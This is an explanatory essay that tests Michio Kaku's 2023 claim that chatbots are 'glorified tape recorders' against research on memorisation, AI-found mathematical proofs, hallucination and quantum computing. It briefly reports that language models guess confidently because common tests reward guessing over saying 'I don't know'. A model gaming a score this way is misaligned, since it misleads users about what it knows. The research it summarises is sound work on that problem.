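# Michio Kaku's view that chatbots are "glorified tape recorders"

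## What Kaku said on CNN in August 2023

Michio Kaku is an American theoretical physicist and a bestselling author of popular science. On 13 August 2023 he told CNN host Fareed Zakaria that a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that converses with people, is "a glorified tape recorder". He also said that computing was entering a new stage with the quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles such as electrons. The tape-recorder phrase was in headlines by the next day.

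Kaku made his name in string theory, which describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings. In 1974 he and the physicist Keiji Kikkawa published the first papers on string field theory, a version of the theory in which strings can appear, join and split. Specialists still use their version. For example, *Mapping between Witten and Lightcone String Field Theories* (Erler and Matsunaga, 2020) proposed a way to convert a later formulation into it. Kaku has taught at City College since 1973 and holds its Semat professorship. General readers know him from radio, television and bestsellers such as *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), *Physics of the Future* (2011) and *The Future of the Mind* (2014). His staff page, City College of New York's *Michio Kaku*, gives his research interests as string field theory and the search for one theory of the four fundamental forces, and includes neither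 AI nor quantum computing among them. In *Book Review*, a hostile review of Kaku's book on quantum computers from May 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Kaku "appears to have had zero prior engagement with quantum computing". Kaku may still be right about either subject, but he has no research record in these fields, so his claims have to be judged on their arguments.

### The interview

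The occasion for the interview was Kaku's book *Quantum Supremacy: How the Quantum Computer Revolution Will Change Everything*, which Doubleday had published that spring and he had been promoting for months. In May he appeared on *MetroFocus*, a New York public television programme. The blurb for the clip, PBS's *QUANTUM LEAP* (2023), already included the claim that the technology that will change humanity is not AI.

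Kaku appeared on Zakaria's programme in a taped segment of under seven minutes, including the introduction. The hour also covered Ukraine, Niger and the American economy. The rush transcript, CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023), has some slips, but the exchange is clear enough to follow line by line. Zakaria compared quantum computing with AI before Kaku spoke. At the top of the hour he told viewers that quantum computing would "make today's AI look like child's play", and before the commercial break he said it could be an even bigger revolution than AI. He then asked Kaku for his take on ChatGPT and other chatbots.

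Kaku's answer, about 150 words long, is everything he said about chatbots in the segment. He began by saying "I think the media is hyperventilating" over the implications of chatbots. He granted that they are productive, that they will speed up the production of "materials" (he seems to have meant written material), and that this could be an advance for society. People also dwell on the negative side, he said, because they are afraid.

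Kaku then compared chatbots to tape recorders. He said a chatbot takes "snippets of what is on the Web" that people have written, joins them and presents the result as its own creation. The comparison draws on magnetic tape, which editors cut and rejoined in a new order. People think the result is human, Kaku said, when the program has only rearranged what was already on the internet. He called it a very advanced tape recorder that does not understand what is true and what is false, or what is slander and what is reality, and said that this understanding "has to be put in by a human."

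Zakaria then asked whether "the real shift" would come with quantum computing. Kaku responded with a three-stage history of computing rather than a yes or no. In his account, people first computed with sticks, stones, gears and pulleys. Around the Second World War they switched to electricity and transistors, which led to the microchip and to machines that work in zeros and ones. (The transistor dates from 1947, and wartime electronic computers used vacuum tubes.) The third stage, now beginning, is quantum. Kaku said that nature computes with electron waves, not zeros and ones, and that Silicon Valley "could become a rust belt" if it fails to join in.

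Kaku spent the rest of the segment explaining how quantum computers work and what they might be for. He compared a transistor, which has two states, to an atom that spins either up or down. In a quantum computer, he said, the electron can point at any angle, which gives infinitely more states. (The basic unit is the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it.) He illustrated the advantage with a mouse in a maze. He said a digital computer works through the decision at every junction, which takes forever, whereas a quantum computer "instantly analyzes" every route at once. The book contains the same illustration, and Aaronson counts it among the most basic errors people make about quantum computers.

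Zakaria asked what the machine looks like, and Kaku compared it to a chandelier. He said that most of what one sees is cooling pipes, which keep the working part at the bottom close to absolute zero because a sneeze a block away could ruin the calculation. Zakaria then remarked that AI needs much more power and cooling than the brain. Kaku agreed that nature is ahead, saying that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each connected to 10,000 others, and runs at room temperature. He closed by saying that cancer, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's are diseases at the molecular level, and that people are powerless to cure them until they learn "the language of nature".

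Zakaria, not Kaku, said in the segment that quantum computing matters more than AI, and Kaku did not dispute it. Kaku had made the comparison explicitly that spring on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to an unofficial transcript, OGJRE's *Michio Kaku on Quantum Computing and AI Chat-bots*, he described chatbots as a matter of software and then said "quantum computers is bigger than that". So it is fair to attribute the claim to him.

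### What the press added

The view that people's fears of AI are unfounded is harder to attribute to Kaku. Eva Rothenberg's CNN article about the interview, *AI fears overblown?*, opened by reporting that Kaku considered the public's anxiety "misguided", but that was Rothenberg's word. "Overblown" was not Kaku's word either. It appeared in questions in the article's headline and the programme's rundown of the day's topics. Kaku conceded that chatbots "could be" an advance for society, but Rothenberg wrote more definitely that they will benefit it.

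Other outlets went further. Business Insider's *A theoretical physicist says AI is just a ‘glorified tape recorder’* (2023) dropped the question mark and described Kaku as shutting down fears about AI. TechSpot presented him as the latest scientist to join the debate on whether AI could destroy humanity. In May 2023 a group of experts and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had warned that AI might cause human extinction and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In June Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on AI, had called the alleged threat "preposterously ridiculous", and TechSpot put Kaku on his side. PC Gamer's *AI chatbots and large language models* took a similar line and joked about killer cyborgs.

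No one mentioned jobs, extinction, or loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop) in the aired exchange. Kaku said that people were afraid but did not say of what, and the only harm he came close to naming was slander.

Some outlets also misquoted Kaku. PC Gamer attributed to him the sentence "AI cannot distinguish true from false", which is not in the transcript, though he said something close to it. TechSpot quoted him as believing that quantum computers will "unravel the secrets of the universe", which he did not say on the programme. Hetzner's Fortune article, *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’* (2023), kept closer to the subject of the interview, in which Kaku complained about media excitement and then made a case for quantum computing. But Hetzner wrote that Kaku likened the parallel processing of quantum computers to that of the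 brain, which Kaku did not quite do. Hetzner also cited a similar criticism from the former Google researcher Meredith Whittaker, who had told NBC in May that chatbots were "a sort of warped mirror" of the past 20 years of the internet.

Journalists understandably connected the tape recorder comparison to fears about the end of the world, since a machine that only plays back what people have written has no plans of its own and would give no reason for such fears. Kaku did not draw that conclusion on CNN, and a few months earlier he had drawn nearly the opposite one from the same premise. He told Rogan that a chatbot is like a teenager who plagiarises other people's essays, and that nothing creative or new comes from it. He also said that his publisher employs a fact checker and that chatbots have none, which is "the reason why they're so dangerous". A program that combines pieces of text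 without checking whether they are true can include a rant or a lie without the reader noticing. In December 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence* page of the Official Website of Dr. Michio Kaku introduced a Fox News appearance by calling AI a double-edged sword, "equal parts threat and opportunity".

### How a chatbot produces an answer

PC Gamer found Kaku's logic hard to fault, and explained it by wrongly describing language models as "huge databases packed with data scraped from the internet". If they were databases, the tape recorder would be a good comparison, since a database also stores things and gives them back.

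The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Each piece, called a token, is a word or part of one. The model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next.

The parameters start out random, so the estimates are worthless until training improves them. If the training text contains the sentence "The mouse ran through the maze," for example, the model receives "The mouse ran through the" and might assign a probability of 2% to "maze". The training program compares this estimate with the word that actually follows and computes an error score. The score is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, which here is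 –ln(0.02), or about 3.9. A probability of 50% would have scored about 0.7, and a probability of 100% would have scored zero. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score and moves on to the next stretch of text. After an enormous number of these steps, the model has learned spelling, grammar, many facts, and much about how explanations and arguments usually proceed, because all of these help to predict the next word.

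After this training, the model can continue a text but is not yet good at answering questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on conversations. People write answers to sample questions for the model to imitate, and they compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Kaku's remark that truth "has to be put in by a human" has some basis here, although raters contribute their own judgement of which answer is better, and they can prefer an answer that is confident but wrong.

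When someone asks the finished chatbot a question, the question becomes the text to continue. If a user asks for a sentence about a mouse and the answer so far is "The mouse ran through the", the model might give "maze" a probability of 40%, "house" 25% and "grass" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, perhaps "house", and adds it to the text. It then repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The same question can therefore get different answers.

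A tape recorder is a poor description of this procedure, because the program never looks up a sentence and copies it. After training, the model contains only its parameters, not a file of the training text. Some chatbots can also search the web, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot could in 2023. The pages they find become part of the text to continue, but the model still generates the answer one token at a time.

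Kaku could still have been right about what chatbots produce. Models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation, and a program could in principle choose every word separately and still never produce anything that wasn't already on the web. He also had a point about truth, because the basic procedure has no step that checks statements against the world. A model therefore produces a hallucination, which is a false statement presented as fact, in the same way as it produces a true statement.

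ChatGPT was less than nine months old in August 2023, and its main rivals, from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, were newer. These chatbots could draft essays, business plans and short computer programs, and Rogan's conversation with Kaku touched on their ability to pass a bar exam. But their hallucinations were easy to find. They mixed fact with fiction in the same confident tone, and sometimes failed at simple arithmetic. They mostly answered one message at a time and did nothing between messages. The leading models of December 2026 also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves or in teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use AI.

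Kaku's position, as he and the press put it in 2023, comes down to three claims:

- Chatbots only rearrange what is already on the web. Kaku said this outright, both to Zakaria and to Rogan.
- Quantum computing is a larger change than AI. Kaku accepted this from Zakaria and had told Rogan so himself.
- The fear of AI is overdone. Kaku accused the media of hyperventilating, and the headlines supplied most of the rest.

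## Does a chatbot only rearrange what is on the web?

Kaku's remark to Zakaria contains three premises: that a chatbot's answers consist of stored pieces of text, that nothing in them is new, and that the program cannot tell true from false unless a human supplies the truth. One of these can be right while another is wrong. For example, a collage made entirely of old pieces can still be a new picture, and a program that stored no text could still produce falsehoods.

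### Parrots, mirrors and blurry pictures

The linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already introduced the "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They meant that a language model strings together pieces of language from its training text, guided by how such pieces usually combine and "without any reference to meaning". Of other critics' metaphors, this is the closest to Kaku's view because it includes both the splicing and the lack of understanding. But "stochastic" means random, and a process that picks words partly at random can easily produce a sentence that nobody has written before.

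The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different comparison in his February 2023 New Yorker article, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The JPEG format shrinks a photograph by discarding detail, which the computer later replaces with something plausible. A tape recording keeps the exact words, but Chiang argued that a language model keeps only the gist of the web and that hallucinations are gaps it has filled badly.

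Meredith Whittaker's "warped mirror" comparison is mainly a criticism of chatbots' source, the internet. If chatbots reflect the internet, they also reflect its errors and prejudices, and that could be true however they store the text. In the fuller quotation that Hetzner printed beside Kaku's remark, Whittaker also described chatbots as "designed to spit out things that seem plausible". Of these comparisons, Kaku's depends most on word-for-word storage, which researchers have measured.

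### Are the answers made of stored snippets?

A tape recorder needs enough tape for everything it plays back. So one way to test the first premise is to compare how much a model can store with how much text it was trained on.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model can store. A model that completes a sentence correctly may have memorised it or worked it out from general patterns such as grammar. To separate the two, they trained models on random data, which has no patterns, so a model could do better than chance only by memorising. As they increased the amount of data, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (A bit is a single 0 or 1, and one letter of ordinary text takes up 8 of them.) Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier used invented facts to estimate about 2 bits per parameter.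 *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as a rough range.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could store about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, that is 60 trillion characters, or 60,000 gigabytes, about 1,900 times what the model could store. Even if a very good program compressed the text to 1 bit per character, it would still be about 240 times too big, and a model would need roughly 17 trillion parameters to hold it all. This is only an estimate, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, but an error of two or three times would not close the gap.

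So the model cannot contain all of its training text, but it could still contain a lot of it. The first Harry Potter novel has roughly 440,000 characters. At 1 bit per character, Llama 3.1 70B could hold more than half a million books of that length if it stored nothing else.

At least one language model has memorised entire books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They tested whether the models would continue passages from the books word for word. To have even a 50% chance of reproducing a run of 50 tokens exactly, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5). General knowledge of English is not enough to predict a novel that accurately. Most of the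 models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, and the researchers could get it to produce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

The likely reason is repetition. Each time a passage appears in training, the model becomes a little more likely to produce it. People have copied and quoted famous books all over the web, while an ordinary web page may appear only once.

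The tape recorder is a better comparison than Chiang's for famous texts, since nothing about the Harry Potter text is blurry, but Chiang's is better for most other text. When Morris and colleagues gave models more and more data, the models memorised until they reached capacity. After that they memorised less of any particular passage and began to generalise, doing better on text they had not seen. An example in Chiang's essay illustrates why this might happen. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic, because a program that has the rules no longer needs the sums. Chiang thought the models of the time had not worked out those rules.

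Kaku could reply that he said "snippets", not books, but then his argument depends on how long a snippet is. If two or three words are enough, nearly everything anyone writes consists of snippets from the web, including Kaku's books. If a snippet has to be a paragraph, the premise is false of most of what a chatbot produces.

### Is nothing in them new?

Anyone can make a new sentence by cutting up a newspaper, so a harder test is whether a model can produce something new, correct and worth knowing. Mathematics is the best place to apply this test because people can agree on whether a problem was open and whether a proof is right. Kaku had no examples of such results to consider in August 2023, but by December 2026 there were hundreds.

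The clearest example involves a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a set of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition lists three variables with a value for each, and it is met if at least one of them has its listed value. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. Computer scientists care about 3-SAT because they can translate a wide range of other problems, such as scheduling, into it.

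The obvious method is to try every combination. With n variables there are 2ⁿ of them, which for 100 variables is more than a million trillion trillion. Cleverer methods take far fewer steps, but their running time still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is some fixed number c above zero such that every method needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps. If they are right, someone may still find a faster method, but its running time will also grow exponentially.

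Many researchers built on the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. In one example, if the hypothesis were true, the obvious method for finding k people in a network who all know each other would be essentially the best possible. Gasarch had co-written a new book on such results, and Fortnow called the book "badly timed".

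The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c works. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding whether one exists. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Those tokens amount to roughly ten million words of working. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper more readable. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. An OpenAI model found a similar result independently.

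This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot "simply rearranges" what is on the internet. The web had many papers that assumed the hypothesis and no refutation of it, so a program that only repeated the literature would have repeated the assumption.

The result is new, but it has limits. It does not settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for some other well-known hard problems. It also has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better version of OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold such an input.

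Two other results are more famous. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions the hypothesis in its generalised form. In December Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude, with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller space into itself.

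### The reply that it is all recombination

Kaku could accept all this and still say, with good evidence, that the models recombine old techniques. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, including several on the octonions, a number system with eight dimensions. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an "elementary and self-contained" 18-page proof, so a proof did not need exotic new mathematics. The main ideas were Mazor and Pass's own, though they used ChatGPT extensively.

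A related case supports Kaku's view even more. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier in which Gasarch wrote that experts widely believed no method could be substantially faster. In autumn 2026 an internal Anthropic model found one that was. A complexity theorist who helped write up the proof recognised the approach, having thought of it years before. A student had tried it on several cases without success and left notes in 2023.

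The theorist then tested two publicly available Claude models. When given the student's notes, a 1982 paper and a paper of related conjectures, both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. After one more prompt, they had essentially the whole result. Without the notes, each model failed all three times. The theorist concluded that the machine had succeeded only because of the field's accumulated work. That seems right, but the notes were unpublished, so the internal model presumably reached the same approach without them. It also found the case where the approach works, which the people had missed.

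Mathematicians had similar reactions to OpenAI's release of 6 October. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeated the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. Sauer had found one of their own tricks in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on another of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. In messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

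Even if all these proofs used only old techniques, it is not clear that this would distinguish models from people. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that is already known. Kaku's own string field theory, for example, combined two existing theories, string theory and quantum field theory, and nobody would call that playing back a tape. If "rearranging" describes the 3-SAT result, it also describes string field theory, and the claim then applies to every thinker, not just to chatbots.

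The claim is meaningful only if some result would count against it, and whoever makes it should name that result in advance. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics pick a feat that AI has not managed yet, then pick another once it has. Some people have changed their minds. The computer scientist Donald Knuth learned in March 2026 that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks, and wrote that it was time to revise his "opinions about 'generative AI'" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

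A narrower version of Kaku's claim, that models cannot find questions other people then want to work on, could still be tested. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians on Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. In the cases above, people had posed the problems and decided that they were important, so the solutions are not much evidence either way.

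### Can it tell true from false?

Kaku's third premise holds up better than the others. The basic procedure does not check facts, but models do have some internal signal of whether they have learned a given fact.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. One group of features, active by default, leads the model to say that it can't answer. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people switch the refusal off and the model answers. The refusal stays on for an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially turned up the "known" features while asking about Batkin, the model began to make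 things up, such as that Batkin played chess.

The same mechanism can go wrong without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model lacked information about his papers. The model therefore detects something closer to familiarity than to truth, though a tape recorder has no such ability.

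Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why such errors are common. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised them can only guess. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

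Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better. Kalai and colleagues suggested taking points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. OpenAI's post about the paper compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A version of GPT-5 declined about half of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is nearly as many right answers with about a third as many errors.

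Those are 2025 models, but stronger ones still misjudge what they know, in both directions. In the 3SUM experiment, one of the models without the notes said it didn't think a refutation existed along that route, though one did. With the notes, both models found the right answer and then doubted it because it seemed too surprising. In August 2026, Anthropic described a similar case in which Claude at first doubted its own partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and needed some encouragement to finish.

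In mathematics, checking whether a proof is correct no longer depends entirely on humans. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so no human has to judge or even understand the steps. People still have to check that the formal statement being proved matches what they meant. Szeider did this for OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that the Lean version correctly states a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

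OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows the difference that checking makes. It has a Lean certificate, which verifies the logic but not whether the cited papers are relevant. Moshkovitz found the written version almost unreadable without AI help, with citations that were "often irrelevant and confusing".

Most questions people ask chatbots are more like the citations than the logic. Kaku's example was slander, and no program can determine from rules alone whether an accusation against someone is true. A chatbot can search for sources and compare them, but someone must first have found out what happened.

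## Is quantum computing the bigger revolution?

The three stages of computing that Kaku described to Zakaria did not include AI, but his book is more favorable to it. The first chapter, *End of the Age of Silicon* (2023), includes a passage headed "Merger of AI and Quantum Computers". There Kaku writes that AI is good at learning from mistakes, but the amount of data it has to process can overwhelm an ordinary computer. He thinks quantum computers could process that data instead. On the day CNN broadcast the interview, Slashdot's *Will Quantum Computing Supercharge AI* repeated Kaku's statement in the South China Morning Post that quantum computers can give AI "the computational muscle it needs".

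The book therefore treats the two technologies as partners. The ranking of one above the other comes from the Rogan and CNN interviews and from the press. A photo caption in Hetzner's Fortune article went further and presented Kaku as arguing that chatbots and similar advances are "nothing compared with" what quantum computing has in store. By March 2026 Kaku had added AI to his sequence of technological stages. On the podcast Mayim Bialik's Breakdown (2026), he listed the Industrial Revolution, electricity, the transistor and AI, followed by quantum computing as a fifth stage that is just beginning.

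Kaku seems to think that quantum computing will come after AI and change more than AI does, partly by making AI stronger. Whether that is plausible depends on what quantum computers can do, and he gets a good deal of this wrong.

### Qubits and the maze

Kaku concludes that qubits have "almost unlimited power" because a spinning atom can point in any direction. On StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* (2023), he called quantum computers "infinitely more powerful" than digital ones.

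A qubit does have infinitely many possible states, but so does a dial that can point in any direction. In the simplest case, two numbers called amplitudes describe the qubit, one for each outcome, and the square of an amplitude is the probability of that outcome. One of Kaku's examples is an atom that spins up 10% of the time and down 90% of the time. Its amplitudes could be 0.316 and 0.949, because 0.316² ≈ 0.1 and 0.949² ≈ 0.9. Physicists call this combined state a superposition. Unlike reading a dial, measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or 1, and it destroys the superposition.

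A quantum computer's power comes from amplitudes, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel each other out. A quantum algorithm is a series of operations that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel and those of right answers add up. This works only for problems where someone has found a suitable series of operations.

Kaku's mouse in a maze illustrates the difference. Suppose only one of a maze's 1,000,000 paths leads out. Twenty qubits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible readings, enough to give every path a number. The computer can put the qubits into an equal superposition of all the paths, then run a check for the exit on the whole superposition at once. Kaku is right to that extent. But each path has an amplitude of 1/1,000, so its probability is one in a million. Measuring the qubits at this point gives one random path, which is no better than guessing.

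Grover's algorithm, which the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996, increases the amplitude of the right path before the measurement. Each step has two parts:

- The computer flips the sign of the right path's amplitude, from 0.001 to –0.001. Nobody needs to know which path this is, because the check for the exit picks it out.
- The computer reflects every amplitude about the average, so that a value below the average moves the same distance above it. The average is still almost exactly 0.001, so the right path moves from –0.001 to about 0.003 and the others barely change.

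The next step raises the right path's amplitude to about 0.005. After 100 steps the chance of measuring the right path is about 4%, and after 785 steps it is almost 100%. The computer then has to stop, because further steps reduce the chance.

An ordinary computer that tries the paths one by one needs about 500,000 tries on average. Grover's algorithm therefore takes about 640 times fewer steps, but it doesn't give an instant answer. Computer scientists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if all it can do is check paths.

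Ordinary programs can also use the layout of a maze. For example, a grid of 11 by 11 junctions has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners. A program that marks the junctions it has visited needs to visit at most 121 junctions, whereas Grover's algorithm would need about 340 steps to search the list of routes.

Aaronson uses the phrase "Misconception of Misconceptions" for the idea that a quantum computer simply analyses every path at once. He also complains that the book never explains how any quantum algorithm works and doesn't mention Grover's algorithm. Kaku does know that probability is involved. In an interview with the London School of Economics, *As the golden age of silicon comes to an end* (Kaku, 2021), he said that for a quantum computer two plus two is "most likely four". That is also misleading, because a quantum computer without hardware errors can do exact arithmetic.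 Probability matters when the machine holds a superposition of several answers.

Reviews of the book from outside the field were more mixed. Kirkus Reviews called it "an important guide to a crucial part of the tech future", while Publishers Weekly found it hard to follow and called it "a rare misfire". Kirkus also praised Kaku's enthusiasm, but that does not address Aaronson's objections.

### Molecules and disease

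Kaku bases his case for quantum medicine on electron waves, writing that digits are "too crude" to describe them. He concludes that digital computers can never model molecules accurately, even with infinite time, and so cannot explain diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. When StarTalk host Neil deGrasse Tyson suggested that an ordinary computer could perhaps solve such problems but would take a thousand years, Kaku replied, "Or an infinite amount of time, right?"

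Tyson was closer. As Aaronson points out, an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can if it has exponentially more time. It can store every amplitude as accurately as the problem needs, so digits are not too crude. The difficulty is the number of amplitudes, which doubles with each extra qubit. Google's Sycamore chip has 53 qubits, so it has 2⁵³ amplitudes, or about 9 million billion. To imitate Sycamore in full, an ordinary computer would need 72 million billion bytes of memory, at 8 bytes per amplitude. (The book gives 72 "billion billion", which is a thousand times too many. Bialik gave the right figure on the podcast.) Sycamore itself cannot store that much data, since a measurement returns only 53 bits.

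A system of 300 qubits would have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe, so Kaku has a point about large quantum systems that need an exact treatment. But chemists can often use approximations. Aaronson considers faster progress in biochemistry through quantum simulation plausible but "very far from guaranteed", because quantum computers have to beat the best methods on ordinary computers. Spiropulu and Neven, who support quantum computing, concede in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026) that ordinary methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's lowest-energy state well, but argue that they fall short at calculating how a quantum system changes over time.

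Protein folding is a good test because Kaku chose it himself. Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. On page 21 of the book, Kaku writes that precisely how a protein folds is "beyond the capability of any conventional computer". AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, runs on conventional computers, and Kaku reports on the next page that it has mapped the structures of 350,000 proteins.

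The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because predicting a protein's final shape is different from following how it folds. According to *AI and Quantum Computers*, a reader's summary of the book's AI chapter, Kaku regards the shape as the easy part and thinks only quantum computers can work out how a shape produces a function and design new proteins to order. The claim about design has already proved wrong. David Baker designed new proteins without a quantum computer and received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for predicting protein structures, also without a quantum computer.

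Spiropulu and Neven make a better case for quantum computers here. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures that took scientists fifty years to build. AI does less well where such data are scarce, such as for proteins attached to cell membranes. Researchers at Google and Berkeley have shown that the behaviour of atomic nuclei, which act like tiny magnets, can reveal distances within small organic molecules. A quantum computer could help interpret such measurements for proteins and so give AI more training data. That would be useful, but it would extend what AI has done rather than replace it.

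### Breaking codes

Kaku writes that quantum computers could in principle "break all known cybercodes". The publicity for The Diary Of CEO's *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026), a podcast episode with Kaku released that May, promised to reveal how quantum computers "will soon crack every bank account". Kaku's book is more cautious about timing and puts a machine that can solve real-world problems "many years in the future".

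Quantum computing does threaten one important family of codes. RSA, a widely used system, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would recover them quickly by looking for a repeating pattern.

To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders, which repeat every four steps: 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on. Half of four is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and sometimes a second attempt. For a number with hundreds of digits, the repeating pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find this way. A quantum computer can make the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's length.

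Kaku makes a bad error in explaining why factoring is hard. He writes that the time an ordinary computer needs to factor a number N grows like eᴺ. If N is about a million, eᴺ has more than 434,000 digits. Yet anyone can factor N by trying every divisor up to its square root, which takes at most about 1,000 divisions. Aaronson points out that Kaku has confused N with the number of digits in N. Kaku also doesn't account for much faster methods, such as the number field sieve, that codebreakers have had for decades.

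Many other codes, including AES, which encrypts much of the data people store and send, have no repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. Kaku reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects quantum computers to break the 128-bit version of AES by 2029. The obvious quantum attack is to search the 2¹²⁸ possible keys with Grover's algorithm, which would take about 14 billion billion steps. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 460 years. NIST in fact uses the difficulty of breaking 128-bit AES as the minimum standard for new quantum-resistant codes.

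Cryptographers have also designed replacements for RSA that Shor's algorithm does not break. Aaronson noted in 2023 that the best-known ones, which use geometric grids called lattices, had survived more than 20 years of attempts to find a quantum attack. Programmers had already implemented such replacements when Kaku dismissed them as "not easy to implement".

AI has exposed a weakness in HAWK, one of the quantum-resistant designs. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

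Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work an attack takes. Cutting 128 bits to 64 would divide that work by about 18 billion billion. Grover's algorithm would also halve the strength of AES in bits if anyone had a machine that could run it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

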